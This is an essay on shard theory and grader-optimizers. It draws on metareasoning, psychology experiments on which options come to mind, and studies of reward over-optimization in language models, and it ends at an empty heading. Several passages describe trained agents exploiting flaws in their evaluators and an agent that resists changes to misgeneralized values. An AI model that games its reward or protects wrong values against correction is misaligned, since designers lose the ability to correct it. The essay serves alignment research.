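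An agent can avoid dangerous thoughts only if it can tell which thoughts are worth having. Turner describes a man, Bill, who finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. Bill thinks of the police, but spends a few more seconds looking for other ideas because he has lost diamonds in the past by acting on his first idea. He could try to think of other explanations for where the diamonds went, but he expects that doing so would make him slightly less likely to trace them in time, so he feels like avoiding the thought.

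Each time, Bill is estimating what a thought is worth. Computer scientists call the study of such choices metareasoning, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it an influential treatment in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their *value of computation* is the improvement an agent expects in its decision if it thinks further, minus the cost of the thinking. For a single thought c, this is

VOC(c) = E[ V(best plan after c) ] − V(best plan now) − cost(c)

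Here V is the agent's estimate of how good a plan is. The agent should have the thought with the highest value, and stop thinking and act when no thought has a positive value.

Suppose the woman who gets home at six is about to leave for choir, which she values at 2. If she asks herself what her sister did today, there is a 50% chance that she will remember the interview and decide to ring, which she values at 6. Otherwise she will go to choir. If the effort of asking counts as −0.1, asking has a value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 − 0.1, or 1.9, so it is worth doing. She can work this out without knowing whether she will remember anything.

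Reflective avoidance therefore still involves evaluation, of thoughts as well as plans. It also has to depart from the formula in one way. Suppose the woman has an unopened email from a man who promises to double her savings by Friday, and she predicts that after reading it she would value his scheme at 100. If she puts that number into the formula, reading the email looks very worthwhile. To avoid reading it, she has to judge the scheme by what she thinks of it now, not by what she would think once he had persuaded her.

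But she can't always trust her present judgement over her later one. When she remembers the interview, her later estimate is better because she knows more. The formula works as long as further thinking makes V more accurate on average. Turner's agent has to know in advance which thoughts will inform it and which will mislead it.

Sometimes an agent can easily recognize a danger without examining the plan itself, because a feature shared by the whole category reveals it. The woman can see that the email comes from a stranger who will profit if she agrees, and she may know someone who lost money this way. Turner's agent can likewise recognize a hostile superintelligence from the description "hostile superintelligence".

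Avoiding a dangerous plan is much harder when it starts the same way as a good one. Value-child's fatal operation began with reading about how distraction works, which is sensible for a boy who wants to concentrate. Similarly, an agent improving its method of making diamonds could take many reasonable steps, none of which gave it a reason to stop, and arrive at a process whose yield its world model badly overestimates.

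If the agent overestimates the value of a thought, it may only waste time, but it may also reach a plan that its evaluator wrongly accepts, and no later check would stop it. If it underestimates a thought's value, it never has the thought, and so never gets the evidence that would have corrected the estimate. Excessive caution can therefore last much longer than excessive curiosity. Because the agent picks the thought with the highest estimated value, the optimizer's curse applies to its choice of thoughts as well.

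The estimate also takes some thinking, and the agent can't keep estimating the value of making estimates forever. Bill relies instead on habits he acquired when hasty decisions lost him diamonds. At some level, every agent with limited time has to use habits like these without checking them, and they are only as good as the rewards that formed them.

### When agent and designer disagree about diamonds

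Even an agent that never fooled itself might not give its designers what they wanted. Byrnes argued that Turner's proposal leaves the conflict between agent and designer in place but "off-stage", so there seems to be no conflict if we forget that the designer exists. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and trains an agent that also comes to want diamonds, but has a different idea of what a diamond is. The agent then finds an unusual plan that fits its own idea but not the designer's. It considers the plan an excellent new way to make diamonds, while the designer considers it an exploit.

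Training can cause this mismatch, as in Shah's example of the pictures of diamonds. In another of his examples, trainers reward the agent for the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which leads it to make diamonds. Much later, it fills the universe with clear quartz, which is not a mistake by its own standards. Reflection doesn't help, because an agent that values quartz and thinks carefully about its future will avoid anything that might change that value.

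Shah also questioned whether an agent that values diamonds directly is as free of internal conflict as Turner suggests. Suppose the agent finds a way to make diamonds with less energy, but the stones contain a few impurities. Across fleets of factories, saving even 0.001% adds up to a large amount. The agent isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it stops to think about what it means by "diamond". Shah said one could describe this agent as searching for errors in its own concept and then working to defend the concept against the search. He asked how this differed from the trouble Turner saw in grader-optimizers.

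Turner answered that two agents can have different values without either looking for the other's errors. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks that score well by her standards and badly by his. He granted that things are different when an AI values paperclips and people value love, since the plans it prefers will be consistently bad for people. But he saw this as a powerful agent taking the resources that people need, not as a case of the optimizer's curse.

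The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a designer whose agent fills the universe with quartz instead of diamonds. It matters in practice only if it makes the designer's job easier. A commenter, apparently Turner, argued elsewhere that it does. Trainers would have to reward the agent carefully in every diamond-related situation it met, until it was smart enough to guide its own training. This is far less demanding than creating a rating that stays accurate for every plan a superintelligence could imagine.

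A commenter who was apparently Charles Foster developed this answer in a long exchange with Shah. Designers who want a safe grader-optimizer need both a grader that the agent can't exploit and an agent that cares about the grader's output. Designers who want a values-executor need only an agent that cares about diamonds. Foster didn't think the concept of a diamond would be much harder to teach than the concept of the grader, so he saw no benefit to offset the extra task of making the grader unexploitable. He also said that an agent with slightly wrong values doesn't want to make them more wrong and will try to keep them as they are.

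Shah rewrote Foster's last point to describe a grader-optimizer. In his version, such an agent also has no wish to widen the gap between diamond ratings and diamonds, and it also tries to keep its evaluator unchanged. He asked Foster which part was false. Foster replied that what matters is what an agent's decisions depend on. His example was an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. If someone moves the coin, an agent whose decisions depend on the coin's location will still go to it, but one whose decisions depend on the distance to the right-hand side will run past it. Similarly, an agent whose decisions depend on a grader's output will pursue high ratings even when they don't correspond to diamonds.

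Shah agreed that two problems are usually worse than one, but he thought these two had the same cause, which is that it is hard to evaluate accurately what an AI system is doing. If trainers can't do this, they will sometimes reward thoughts that come from the wrong values, as with the transparent rocks, and so fail to produce a values-executor. If they can, they already have a grader that is hard to fool.

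Shah called this argument "very loose" and said its weakest point was that training good values might require evaluations only about 80% of the way to perfect, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%. This is close to what Turner and Foster believe. Trainers judge a limited number of things that an agent actually does, often before it is very capable, whereas a grader has to withstand an agent trying to defeat it. But nobody in the discussion had measurements of how accurate training has to be, so the argument depends on a guess.

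By the end, Foster said it wasn't obvious which design was better, though he still found values-executors more promising. Both thought that being able to read an agent's reasons for its decisions would help a great deal. Foster would use that ability to give the agent the right values. He thought a grader-optimizer would always need someone to restrain it and would never want the restraint to last. Shah leaned toward grader-optimizers if he had to choose, because designers don't yet know exactly what they want. A grader that is uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people find out.

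### A fourth plan

All sides agree that rewards shape the generator, and the rewards can contain errors. In the example of the woman's three evenings, a film, choir practice and a call to her sister start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and have weights of 1, 2 and 6. Plan D is to send her savings to the man who promises to double them. It occurs to her one time in a million, and she gives it a weight of 100 by mistake, although it is worth nothing.

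When she tilts her generator once, the first three products are still 0.6 each and D's is 0.0001, so D's chance is now about 1 in 18,000. Suppose the same weights then tilt the new generator, and each one after it, as they might if every pleasant evening strengthened the habits that led to it. The table gives the average score of her evenings by her own weights, and their average true worth if the first three weights are correct.

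| Rounds of tilting | C: sister | D: savings | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.006% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.2% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 84% | 4% | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 55% | 43% | 45.9 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | 93.1 | 0.4 |

Her evenings improve for the first three rounds. After that, the score rises faster than before while her evenings get worse. Researchers have also measured this pattern in trained language models. It happens because each round multiplies the odds of D against C by 100/6, or about 17. D starts out 100,000 times less likely than C, so four rounds almost make them equally likely.

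The table also assumes that D only wastes an evening. If D did harm valued at −1,000 on the same scale, the best number of rounds would fall from three to one. Two rounds would then average 2.7, compared with 2.9 for one round, even though D would still come up only once in about 540 evenings.

Searching with an evaluator can be just as dangerous. If the woman keeps her original generator and picks the best of a million drafts, the drafts include D about 63% of the time, and she chooses it whenever they do. With fifty drafts she chooses it one time in 20,000, about as often as after a single round of tilting. Five rounds of tilting are about as risky as searching 2.6 million drafts. A generator mildly shaped by values is therefore much safer than a very wide search, but one shaped many times by the same flawed weights is not, even if it now produces only one idea per evening and no evaluator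 grades that idea.

What counts as mild depends on the size of the error. If D had a weight of ten million, like the rating for the scribbles on the blackboard, one round of tilting would give it a probability of 85%. The result of best-of-n wouldn't change, because best-of-n ignores the size of the scores. So steering the generator can be the riskier method when a rare plan has an enormous error and the size of the error directly affects training.

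Developers partly control how many times the weights are applied. Training with a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model ideally applies the weights once. If developers use each newly trained model as the next starting point and train it on the same reward, they apply the weights again each round, moving further down the table.

The table may be too pessimistic about Turner's proposal because it reweights every plan, including plans the woman has never tried. If she learned only from evenings she had spent, she would have to happen to try D before its high score could strengthen anything. With her original generator, the chance of that in 10,000 evenings, or 27 years, is about 1%. But an AI system may produce a million outputs in training, which raises the chance to 63% at the same odds per output. A learner can also generalize, so a small win on a scratch card might make the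 woman more receptive to the man's offer before she has met one like it.

The table also leaves out reflection. Suppose that the woman is wary of strangers who want her savings, and that in each round she drops plan D 99 times in 100 before acting on it. If this cuts the reinforcement D receives to one hundredth, its effective weight is 1, and each round makes D rarer and calls to her sister more common. Dropping D a little over 94% of the time would be enough to keep it from gaining on C, because that brings its weight below 6. If she were wary in only one round and the original weights applied afterward, dropping D 99% of the time in that round would delay it by less than two rounds.

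This is a good reason to take Turner's second argument seriously, since an imperfect habit of avoiding deception could prevent a large error indefinitely. But the habit must survive training. Each time her caution lapses and she acts on D, she gets a score of 100, which strengthens whatever made her less cautious. The habit also doesn't prevent the kind of error that Byrnes and Shah describe. If plan D were the universe of quartz, the agent would see no deception to avoid, so the habit would stop none of those plans and the table would apply in full.

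### Limits and blind spots

A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely any plan can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to maximizing, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of what a trusted baseline would produce. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any harm that is never negative,

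expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline

If q is 10% in the woman's case, she rings her sister almost every evening, and D's probability rises only from one in a million to one in 100,000. This would be true even if D's weight were ten million. The guarantee is useful only if the baseline is already fairly safe, and Turner doubted that anyone knew how to choose a suitable baseline and cutoff for an ambitious task.

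Mild tilting, quantilizing and a short list of drafts all keep D rare by staying close to the original generator. This also keeps equally rare good plans rare, and none of these methods distinguishes a plan that the woman overrates from one that is as good as it looks. Suppose plan E is to answer an advertisement from a choir in Vienna. It also occurs to her one time in a million and has a weight of 100, but its weight is accurate and the plan would change her life for the better. After one round of tilting, she has a 1 in 18,000 chance of thinking of E, the same as for D. A quantilizer with q at 10% makes E at most ten times as likely as it was under the original generator.

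Her caution could distinguish D from E if it responds to something that only D has. But both plans reach her as surprising offers from strangers. If she turns away 94% of such offers unread, she cuts E's effective weight to 6 as well, and its weight never rises relative to that of a phone call to her sister. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because she won't find out what happened to the choir.

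A reader asked Turner whether guarding an evaluator against bad plans might be worth the effort, because a wider search also finds more good ones. The reply, apparently by Turner, was that an agent with its own values can search through just as many plans that make sense. To do so, the agent has to recognize which plans make sense before examining them, and these early estimates are likely to be worst for unfamiliar plans.

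How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. The woman loses little if she never hears about Vienna, because she still has choir on Tuesdays. But another questioner asked Turner whether any approach could avoid exploits and still let people use AI for things they hadn't thought of in advance, and Turner said yes. Plans like E would be most of the reason to build a system for that purpose.

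## Experiments on which options come to people's minds

Turner and Pope built shard theory on claims about how people think, and psychologists have tested one of these claims directly. The psychologists give people a decision, find out which options occurred to them, and compare those options with the one they chose. The results are hard to interpret because people usually think of good options and also choose good ones. If a woman thinks of pasta for dinner and then cooks it, her liking for pasta may have influenced which options she thought of, which one she chose, or both.

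In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues invented decisions in which people's usual preferences were a poor guide. The researchers predicted that people would tend to think of options with a high stored general value ("steak is good"), then choose among them by their value in the present situation (tonight's guest is a vegetarian).

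### Dinner after dental surgery

In the first study, 202 people recruited online imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed too much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. Then they listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and how good it would be that night. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07, so researchers could separate their effects.

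Of the foods that came to mind for the 185 people in the analysis, 66% were above the midpoint for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability that night, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below. People then chose almost entirely by suitability. Of the foods they picked, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability that night and 3% were below.

This is evidence against the strong form of Turner's claim, which implies that scrambling the scores a person gives her options should make little difference to what she does. Someone who picked at random from the foods that came to mind would have cooked something unsuitable about a third of the time, compared with about one time in thirty for people who scored the foods. But Morris and colleagues had deliberately made stored preferences unhelpful. On an ordinary evening, most of the foods that came to mind would have been good dinners,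 so picking at random would have done much less harm.

Two more studies varied the task. In one, people planned a meal for a friend on crutches and would not eat any of it themselves. In the other, people got the dental story again but also rated how often they ate each food, since a food might come to mind because it is familiar. The table shows how strongly each rating predicted a food's estimated chance of coming to mind, with the other ratings held fixed. The units are standardized, so the numbers in a row are comparable.

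| Decision | People analyzed | General liking | Value in the situation | How often eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dinner after surgery | 185 | 0.47 | 0.16 | not asked |
| Dinner for a friend | 90 | 0.57 | 0.17 | not asked |
| Own dinner, frequency also rated | 105 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The chances are estimates because nobody knows which foods each person could have thought of but didn't. Morris and colleagues assumed that half of the possible dinners are ones a person likes more than average and half are ones they like less. If people know more dinners that they like, random recall would produce some of the same pattern. Familiarity is also hard to separate from liking, since the two ratings correlated at 0.58. And people rated the foods after thinking of them, so some may have inferred that they liked a food because it had come to mind.

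### Months of the year

To avoid these problems, Morris and colleagues needed a known set of options whose values they could assign at random, so they used the twelve months. Each participant first learned that the months were worth different numbers of points, from 1 to 12, by making 132 choices between pairs of them. In a new task, the points no longer mattered. Participants had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, earning from 1 cent for an A up to 26 for a Z. The best answer is May, worth 25 cents, while February earns 2. Afterward, participants reported which months had come to mind.

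Months that had been worth more points came to mind more often, although everyone knew that the points were now irrelevant. Among 324 people, the estimated odds of thinking of the 12-point month were about 42% higher than for the 1-point month. This modest effect would raise a 40% chance of coming to mind to about 49%. The difference in odds was about 26% in a preregistered replication with 373 people, and about 45% between months worth 2 and 14 points in a third study with 326 people. Once a month had come to mind, its third letter strongly affected whether people chose it, but its points had no detectable effect.

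The random points also provide a baseline, which is usually hard to find for a person. People for whom February was worth little are the baseline for those for whom it was worth a lot.

The points affected which months people thought of, which counts against the simplest version of the renaming objection, that generating options is just the later evaluation done earlier. If it were, people would have thought of months for their third letters, regardless of points. A critic can still call the stored value an evaluation. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) suggests that options already carry an "evaluative load" when people think of them. Kalis and colleagues distinguish how pleasant an option feels from how well it serves a goal. Yoga, for example, may be both relaxing and good for flexibility. On this account, generating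 options involves some evaluation, but it can use a different standard from the one that settles the choice.

Two of the follow-up studies tested other explanations, one of which was that people think of the months they have chosen most often. In the third months study, six months were each worth 8 points, but the pairings led people to choose three of them about 13 times each and the other three about 6 times each. The estimated odds of coming to mind were 13% higher for the months chosen more often, but this difference was not statistically detectable (95% confidence interval from 9% lower to 40% higher). A Bayesian comparison favored no effect, but the interval includes an effect of frequency nearly as large as the effect of points.

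The other explanation was that a month worth 12 points stands out because 12 is the number furthest from zero. To test this, Morris and colleagues had about half of 1,787 people learn months that lost between 1 and 12 points. If standing out were the whole explanation, these people should have thought most often of the worst months, but they showed no clear tendency either way. The people who gained points again thought more often of the valuable months. Morris and colleagues suggest that value and extremity may have canceled out in the losing group, or that only stored gains affect what comes to mind. In the three earlier studies, the very worst months had also come to mind somewhat more often than the trend predicted, so standing out probably plays some part.

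In their last two studies, Morris and colleagues asked people to think of bad options on purpose. Half of 387 people named the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and the other half named the one they would least want. Those looking for a bad dinner were over six times more likely to report thinking of a food they liked than the others were to report thinking of one they disliked. Morris and colleagues argue that if value were just another feature to search by, people should find bad dinners as easily as good ones, just as a car buyer can search for cars under $20,000 as easily as for cars over $20,000. The evidence from a version that used months instead of dinners is less secure. One group of 135 people showed a large effect, but another group of 260 showed a smaller one that was not statistically significant.

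### Thoughts that mix the likely with the good

Value also seems to affect what comes to mind when people aren't making a choice. *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) describes these thoughts as a mix of what is likely and what is good. When researchers ask adults for the first example that comes to mind, the answer tends to lie between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. If likelihood and goodness are multiplied, this is a tilted generator, with likelihood as its baseline and goodness as its weights.

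In *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"*, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025) compared the examples that first come to people's minds with their predictions of a random example. They told 397 children and 189 adults about a fictional tool that was better when it was longer, or better when it was shorter. Some participants gave the first example of the tool that came to mind, while others predicted what a random example would be like. The adults' first examples leaned toward the better length, but their predictions did not.

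The youngest children were less able to separate the first example that came to mind from their prediction of a random one. According to the *Supplementary tables*, four- and five-year-olds set a slider at 68 on average for the first example when the ideal was high, and at 23 when it was low. For a random example, the averages were 65 and 45, so their idea of what was good affected their predictions too, though by less than half as much. The adults in this experiment could keep that influence out of their predictions, at least for a simple tool they had just learned about, whereas Pope claimed that values influence what comes to mind even when people are trying to predict something.

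Values might also keep some options out of mind. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives the example of a hungry person who sees a candy bar on a co-worker's desk. He might leave it there because stealing is wrong or because someone might catch him, or taking it may never strike him as something he could do. Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested this in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* by having people judge, either quickly or after reflection, whether various acts were possible.

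According to TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, people called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time when they had to answer quickly, but rarely when they had time to reflect. Time made no real difference for ordinary acts, such as taking a taxi. People therefore seem to filter out some options before deliberating, though more than half of the immoral and irrational ones still got through.

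The experiment is less direct than the one with months because the researchers supplied the acts. It shows that people quickly dismiss some options when someone else suggests them, but not whether they would think of those options unprompted. The result for irrational acts also raises the possibility that people dismiss whatever they don't expect anyone to do. Thieves who see nothing wrong with stealing could help test this, since they would expect theft without disapproving of it.

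### First options in sport and chess

In *Take The First* (2003), Johnson and Raab proposed that people in a familiar but loosely defined situation can do well by acting on the first option they think of. They tested this on athletes in realistic handball situations, and those whose strategies produced fewer options made better and more consistent decisions. Buszard (2013) reports that 60% of participants in the handball research kept their first option as their final decision.

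Taking the first option that comes to mind works only if good options tend to come first, and several studies have found that they do. Hepler (2008), in *Decision-Making in Sport*, showed 72 people videos of basketball and asked what the player with the ball should do next. Participants chose their first option on 70% of trials, and earlier options were better than later ones. But there was no evidence that they would have done better, on average, by thinking of only one option. Taking the first option made them faster and more confident but did not improve their decisions.

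Children show a similar pattern. In *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, 97 children aged 6 to 13 thought of an average of 2.21 options in a soccer task and chose the first one 74% of the time. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, tested 73 children of the same ages on four occasions and also found that better options came earlier.

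A recent attempt to repeat the result in chess was less successful. In the original 2022 study, 34 players of very mixed strength, including grandmasters, listed about three moves for each position, and quality fell with each successive move. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same four positions to 92 players, most of them below the top levels. The first move got slightly higher ratings than later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. These players also kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Raab and colleagues conclude that the first option is reliably better only for stronger players. They had also predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but the stronger players in their sample tended to list more.

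The chess procedure may miss some evaluation. Players had 15 seconds to choose the best move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to decide. Someone can compare several moves in 15 seconds, so the "first option" may be a move the player had already chosen over others they never wrote down.

Even where people's first options are better, experience rather than values may have produced them. A strong player has seen thousands of similar positions, so good moves could come to mind through memory alone, as sanctuaries might for the bookkeeper at the animal charity. To show that values also matter, researchers would need to compare equally skilled players who wanted different things from the game, such as a quick win or a safe draw.

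### Stopping at a large loss

In the experiments so far, each option has been a single act, such as cooking a meal or moving a piece. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of how people search through sequences of moves. Forty-six volunteers used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move gained or lost them a known amount. They started from a random box and had between two and eight moves to earn as much as they could. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

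Some moves incurred a large loss but made a later gain of 140 possible. The loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. People facing the loss of 140 could ignore everything that came after it without lowering their total, because an equally good route that avoided the loss was always available. Ignoring what came after the loss could lower the total when the loss was only 70.

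Huys and colleagues call this *pruning*, because the person cuts off a branch of the tree of possible sequences. Suppose someone considers losing 70 and then gaining 140, but has a probability g of stopping her thoughts at the loss. On average, she will value the sequence at

−70 + (1 − g) × 140

Its true value is 70, but she will value it below zero if g is above 0.5. With a loss of 100, this happens if g is above 0.29. A habit of stopping therefore makes people avoid larger losses more often, even if they never adjust it to the task.

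The volunteers' behavior fitted such a habit. In 40 of the 46, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves, and it did not differ detectably between the groups. An agent that calculated the value of further thinking, as Russell and Wefald recommend, would have stopped less often when stopping lost it more money. The volunteers kept up the habit even though it lost them money. Like value-child's cringe at the thought of daydreaming, the large loss ended a line of thought before there was a complete plan to grade.

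A dislike of losses could produce similar choices without any pruning, so Huys and colleagues compared statistical models. People weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but allowing for this did not remove the evidence for pruning. A model in which people searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices, and the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91%. This evidence is indirect, because Huys and colleagues inferred where people stopped thinking from the buttons they pressed, and a different model might explain the same choices.

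The best model also included a second influence, which complicates the division between generating options and choosing among them. One box was usually worth moving to, even though the move lost 20, because it led to the large gain. When people had only one move left, they could not go on to reach that gain, and the other button would have earned them 20. They still moved to the box on about 40% of those trials. A stored value appears to have affected the choice itself, whereas Morris and colleagues detected no such effect in the months experiment.

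### When stored value misleads

Stored values make mistakes, but working out the value of every option takes too long. Morris and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an agent that has 1,000 possible actions. It can look up stored values for free. Working out what an action is worth today takes 1 unit of time, and carrying it out takes 25. The agent has 1,025 units in all, which is enough to evaluate everything and act once. Both kinds of value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the arithmetic gives roughly these results:

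| How the agent chooses | Average value of each choice | Number of choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stored value | 1.62 | 41 | 66 |
| Best today among the top five by stored value | 2.45 | 34 | 83 |
| Best today among five at random | 1.16 | 34 | 40 |
| Best today among all 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 3 |

In the main simulations, the best number of options to consider was between 2 and 12 whenever stored and present values were imperfectly correlated. In a separate test, 599 participants thought of 3.7 foods on average when choosing a dinner. Considering every option became more reasonable when there were only 20 possible actions and each took a long time to carry out.

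The advantage depends on actions' current values being reasonably similar to their past values. If the correlation were −0.5, the best of the five actions with the highest stored values would be worth about −0.4, worse than an average action. The best of five chosen at random would still be worth 1.16. The agent evaluates its five candidates perfectly in both cases, so the whole loss comes from which candidates it generates.

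Suppose the woman who usually rings her sister learns that her sister has lost her voice. Ringing her still comes to mind, because it has been a good idea so many times, but she rejects it after a moment's thought, so the mistake does almost no harm. Taking her some soup may be a better plan for tonight, but it may never occur to her, because she has never done it before and so has no experience of it going well.

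In the dental studies, foods came to mind largely because people liked them in general, even when they were unsuitable that night. This suggests a process unlike Turner's candy rule, which fires only when the person is hungry and candy seems obtainable. Turner could reply that shards respond only to contexts in which past rewards have shaped them. Most people have learned to think of foods they like when someone mentions dinner, but few have had dental surgery often enough to learn a rule for what to eat afterward. The results fit this version of the theory, and they also mean that the generator will be least sensitive to context when the context is new.

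Suitability did have a small effect on which foods came to mind, so people's ideas adjusted somewhat within 30 seconds. The experiment is a weaker test than the one proposed for the activist, because the dental story changed only the facts of the situation, not what participants cared about. Morris and colleagues mention a 2017 study that comes closer to removing values. In that study, patients with damage to a brain region crucial for storing value had trouble generating options. Brain damage may also affect other abilities, so this result is suggestive at best.

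None of the experiments involved plans like those Turner has in mind. The longest sequences were eight button presses, and the volunteers could see all six boxes throughout. A person planning a career, or an agent planning to make diamonds, has to come up with the intermediate steps, and a step can lead to options that were impossible to think of at the start. Small effects on each thought could then compound over a long plan. If value made each of ten good steps 10% more likely to come to mind, the whole sequence would become about 2.6 times as likely. Alternatively, judgements along the way could correct most of the bias.

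The source of the generator's stored values matters for Goodhart pressure. In the months experiment, the points were unrelated to the third letters, so a month that people overrated on points gained no advantage when they came to choose. There, an exploit would have to meet two unrelated standards. Outside the laboratory, a stored value is largely an average of how things seemed to turn out before, so it is likely to share the evaluator's errors.

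## Experiments that train preferences into language models

Researchers can put the same preference in a language model's generator or in a separate evaluator and compare the results. To put it in the evaluator, they have the model write many answers and let a reward model pick the best one, a method called best-of-n. To put it in the generator, they train the model to write answers the reward model rates highly, then use it without the reward model. Ideally, this training tilts the model exactly as described earlier. If a preference escaped Goodhart pressure simply because it was in the generator, the trained model should keep improving after best-of-n starts to get worse.

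### History: the gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People would have had to judge an enormous number of answers to find the point where they really get worse. The researchers instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure how good the answers were.

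Both methods led to over-optimization. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gain in gold score, R, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends downward. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, and from that peak one can calculate how much of the maximum gain is left as the model moves further.

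| Divergence, relative to the divergence at the peak | Best-of-n: share of the best gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

These shares come from the fitted formulas, which may fail far from the data. But the best-of-n formula passed one good test. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 drafts before checking it on up to 60,000.

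Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare the two methods, so the slower decline in the last column may not mean that a preference in the generator is better protected. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, and some of that movement may be unrelated to either score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score, but that score still peaked and then fell. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they thought this result might depend on their settings.

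If the proxy's errors had all been mild and random, like those in the first table on the optimizer's curse, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy score but would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mostly from answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and keep rewarding length past that point. The same pattern appears in the four-plan example, where the woman's evenings improve for three rounds of tilting and then get worse.

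Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from the training because it was better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the more capable model didn't find the proxy's errors noticeably sooner. Gao and colleagues did not think that either model could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Their experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to exploit a rating's errors even if the model isn't looking for them. It doesn't test the agent that worries Turner most, which understands its evaluator and plans around it.

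They also considered replacing the proxy during training with one trained on fresh comparisons. If the fitted constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy, raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. This gain comes entirely from the term that bends the curve downward. The four-plan example uses the same flawed weights in every round, but new feedback would give someone a chance to notice that the savings scheme is worthless.

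### Preference training without a reward model

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the proxy reward model scores new answers throughout training, so the language model has many chances to come across the proxy's mistakes. Direct preference optimization trains on a fixed set of human comparisons and has no separate reward model to exploit.

DPO still over-optimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons but penalize wrong predictions differently. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how strongly training held each model near its starting point. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one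 from the dataset.

For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting points. The models with the most freedom to move often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once. Win rates fell less with IPO than with the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well.

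The cause may be different, since no reward model was scoring new text. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a finite set of comparisons leaves a lot undecided. Suppose people prefer calling the sister to watching a film six times out of seven, as in the earlier example. With β = 1, DPO fits that preference when the woman's generator produces the two plans equally often. The fit is the same whether it produces each plan half the time or only 1% of the time, and in the second case the other 98% of its plans could be something nobody was asked about, such as sending her savings to a stranger.

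Training starts from a sensible model, so it usually won't produce such an absurd result. But in a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data. The summarizing models also learned simple features such as length, and the smaller ones relied on length more.

Rafailov and colleagues examined the implicit evaluator that a generator is claimed to contain. They computed the score that each trained model implies for an answer and checked how often it ranked people's preferred answer higher. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the model's own answers. A generator can therefore rank a given pair correctly and still write poor answers, because the answers it writes may not resemble either answer in the pair.

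GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, and summarizing Reddit posts is a narrow task, although Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with another model and another dataset. The result still shows that over-optimization can occur without a separate evaluator for the model to exploit. It doesn't show that the models wanted high ratings. Like the agent that fills the universe with quartz, they learned a preference from limited evidence and extended it to cases where it was wrong.

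### What more feedback can buy

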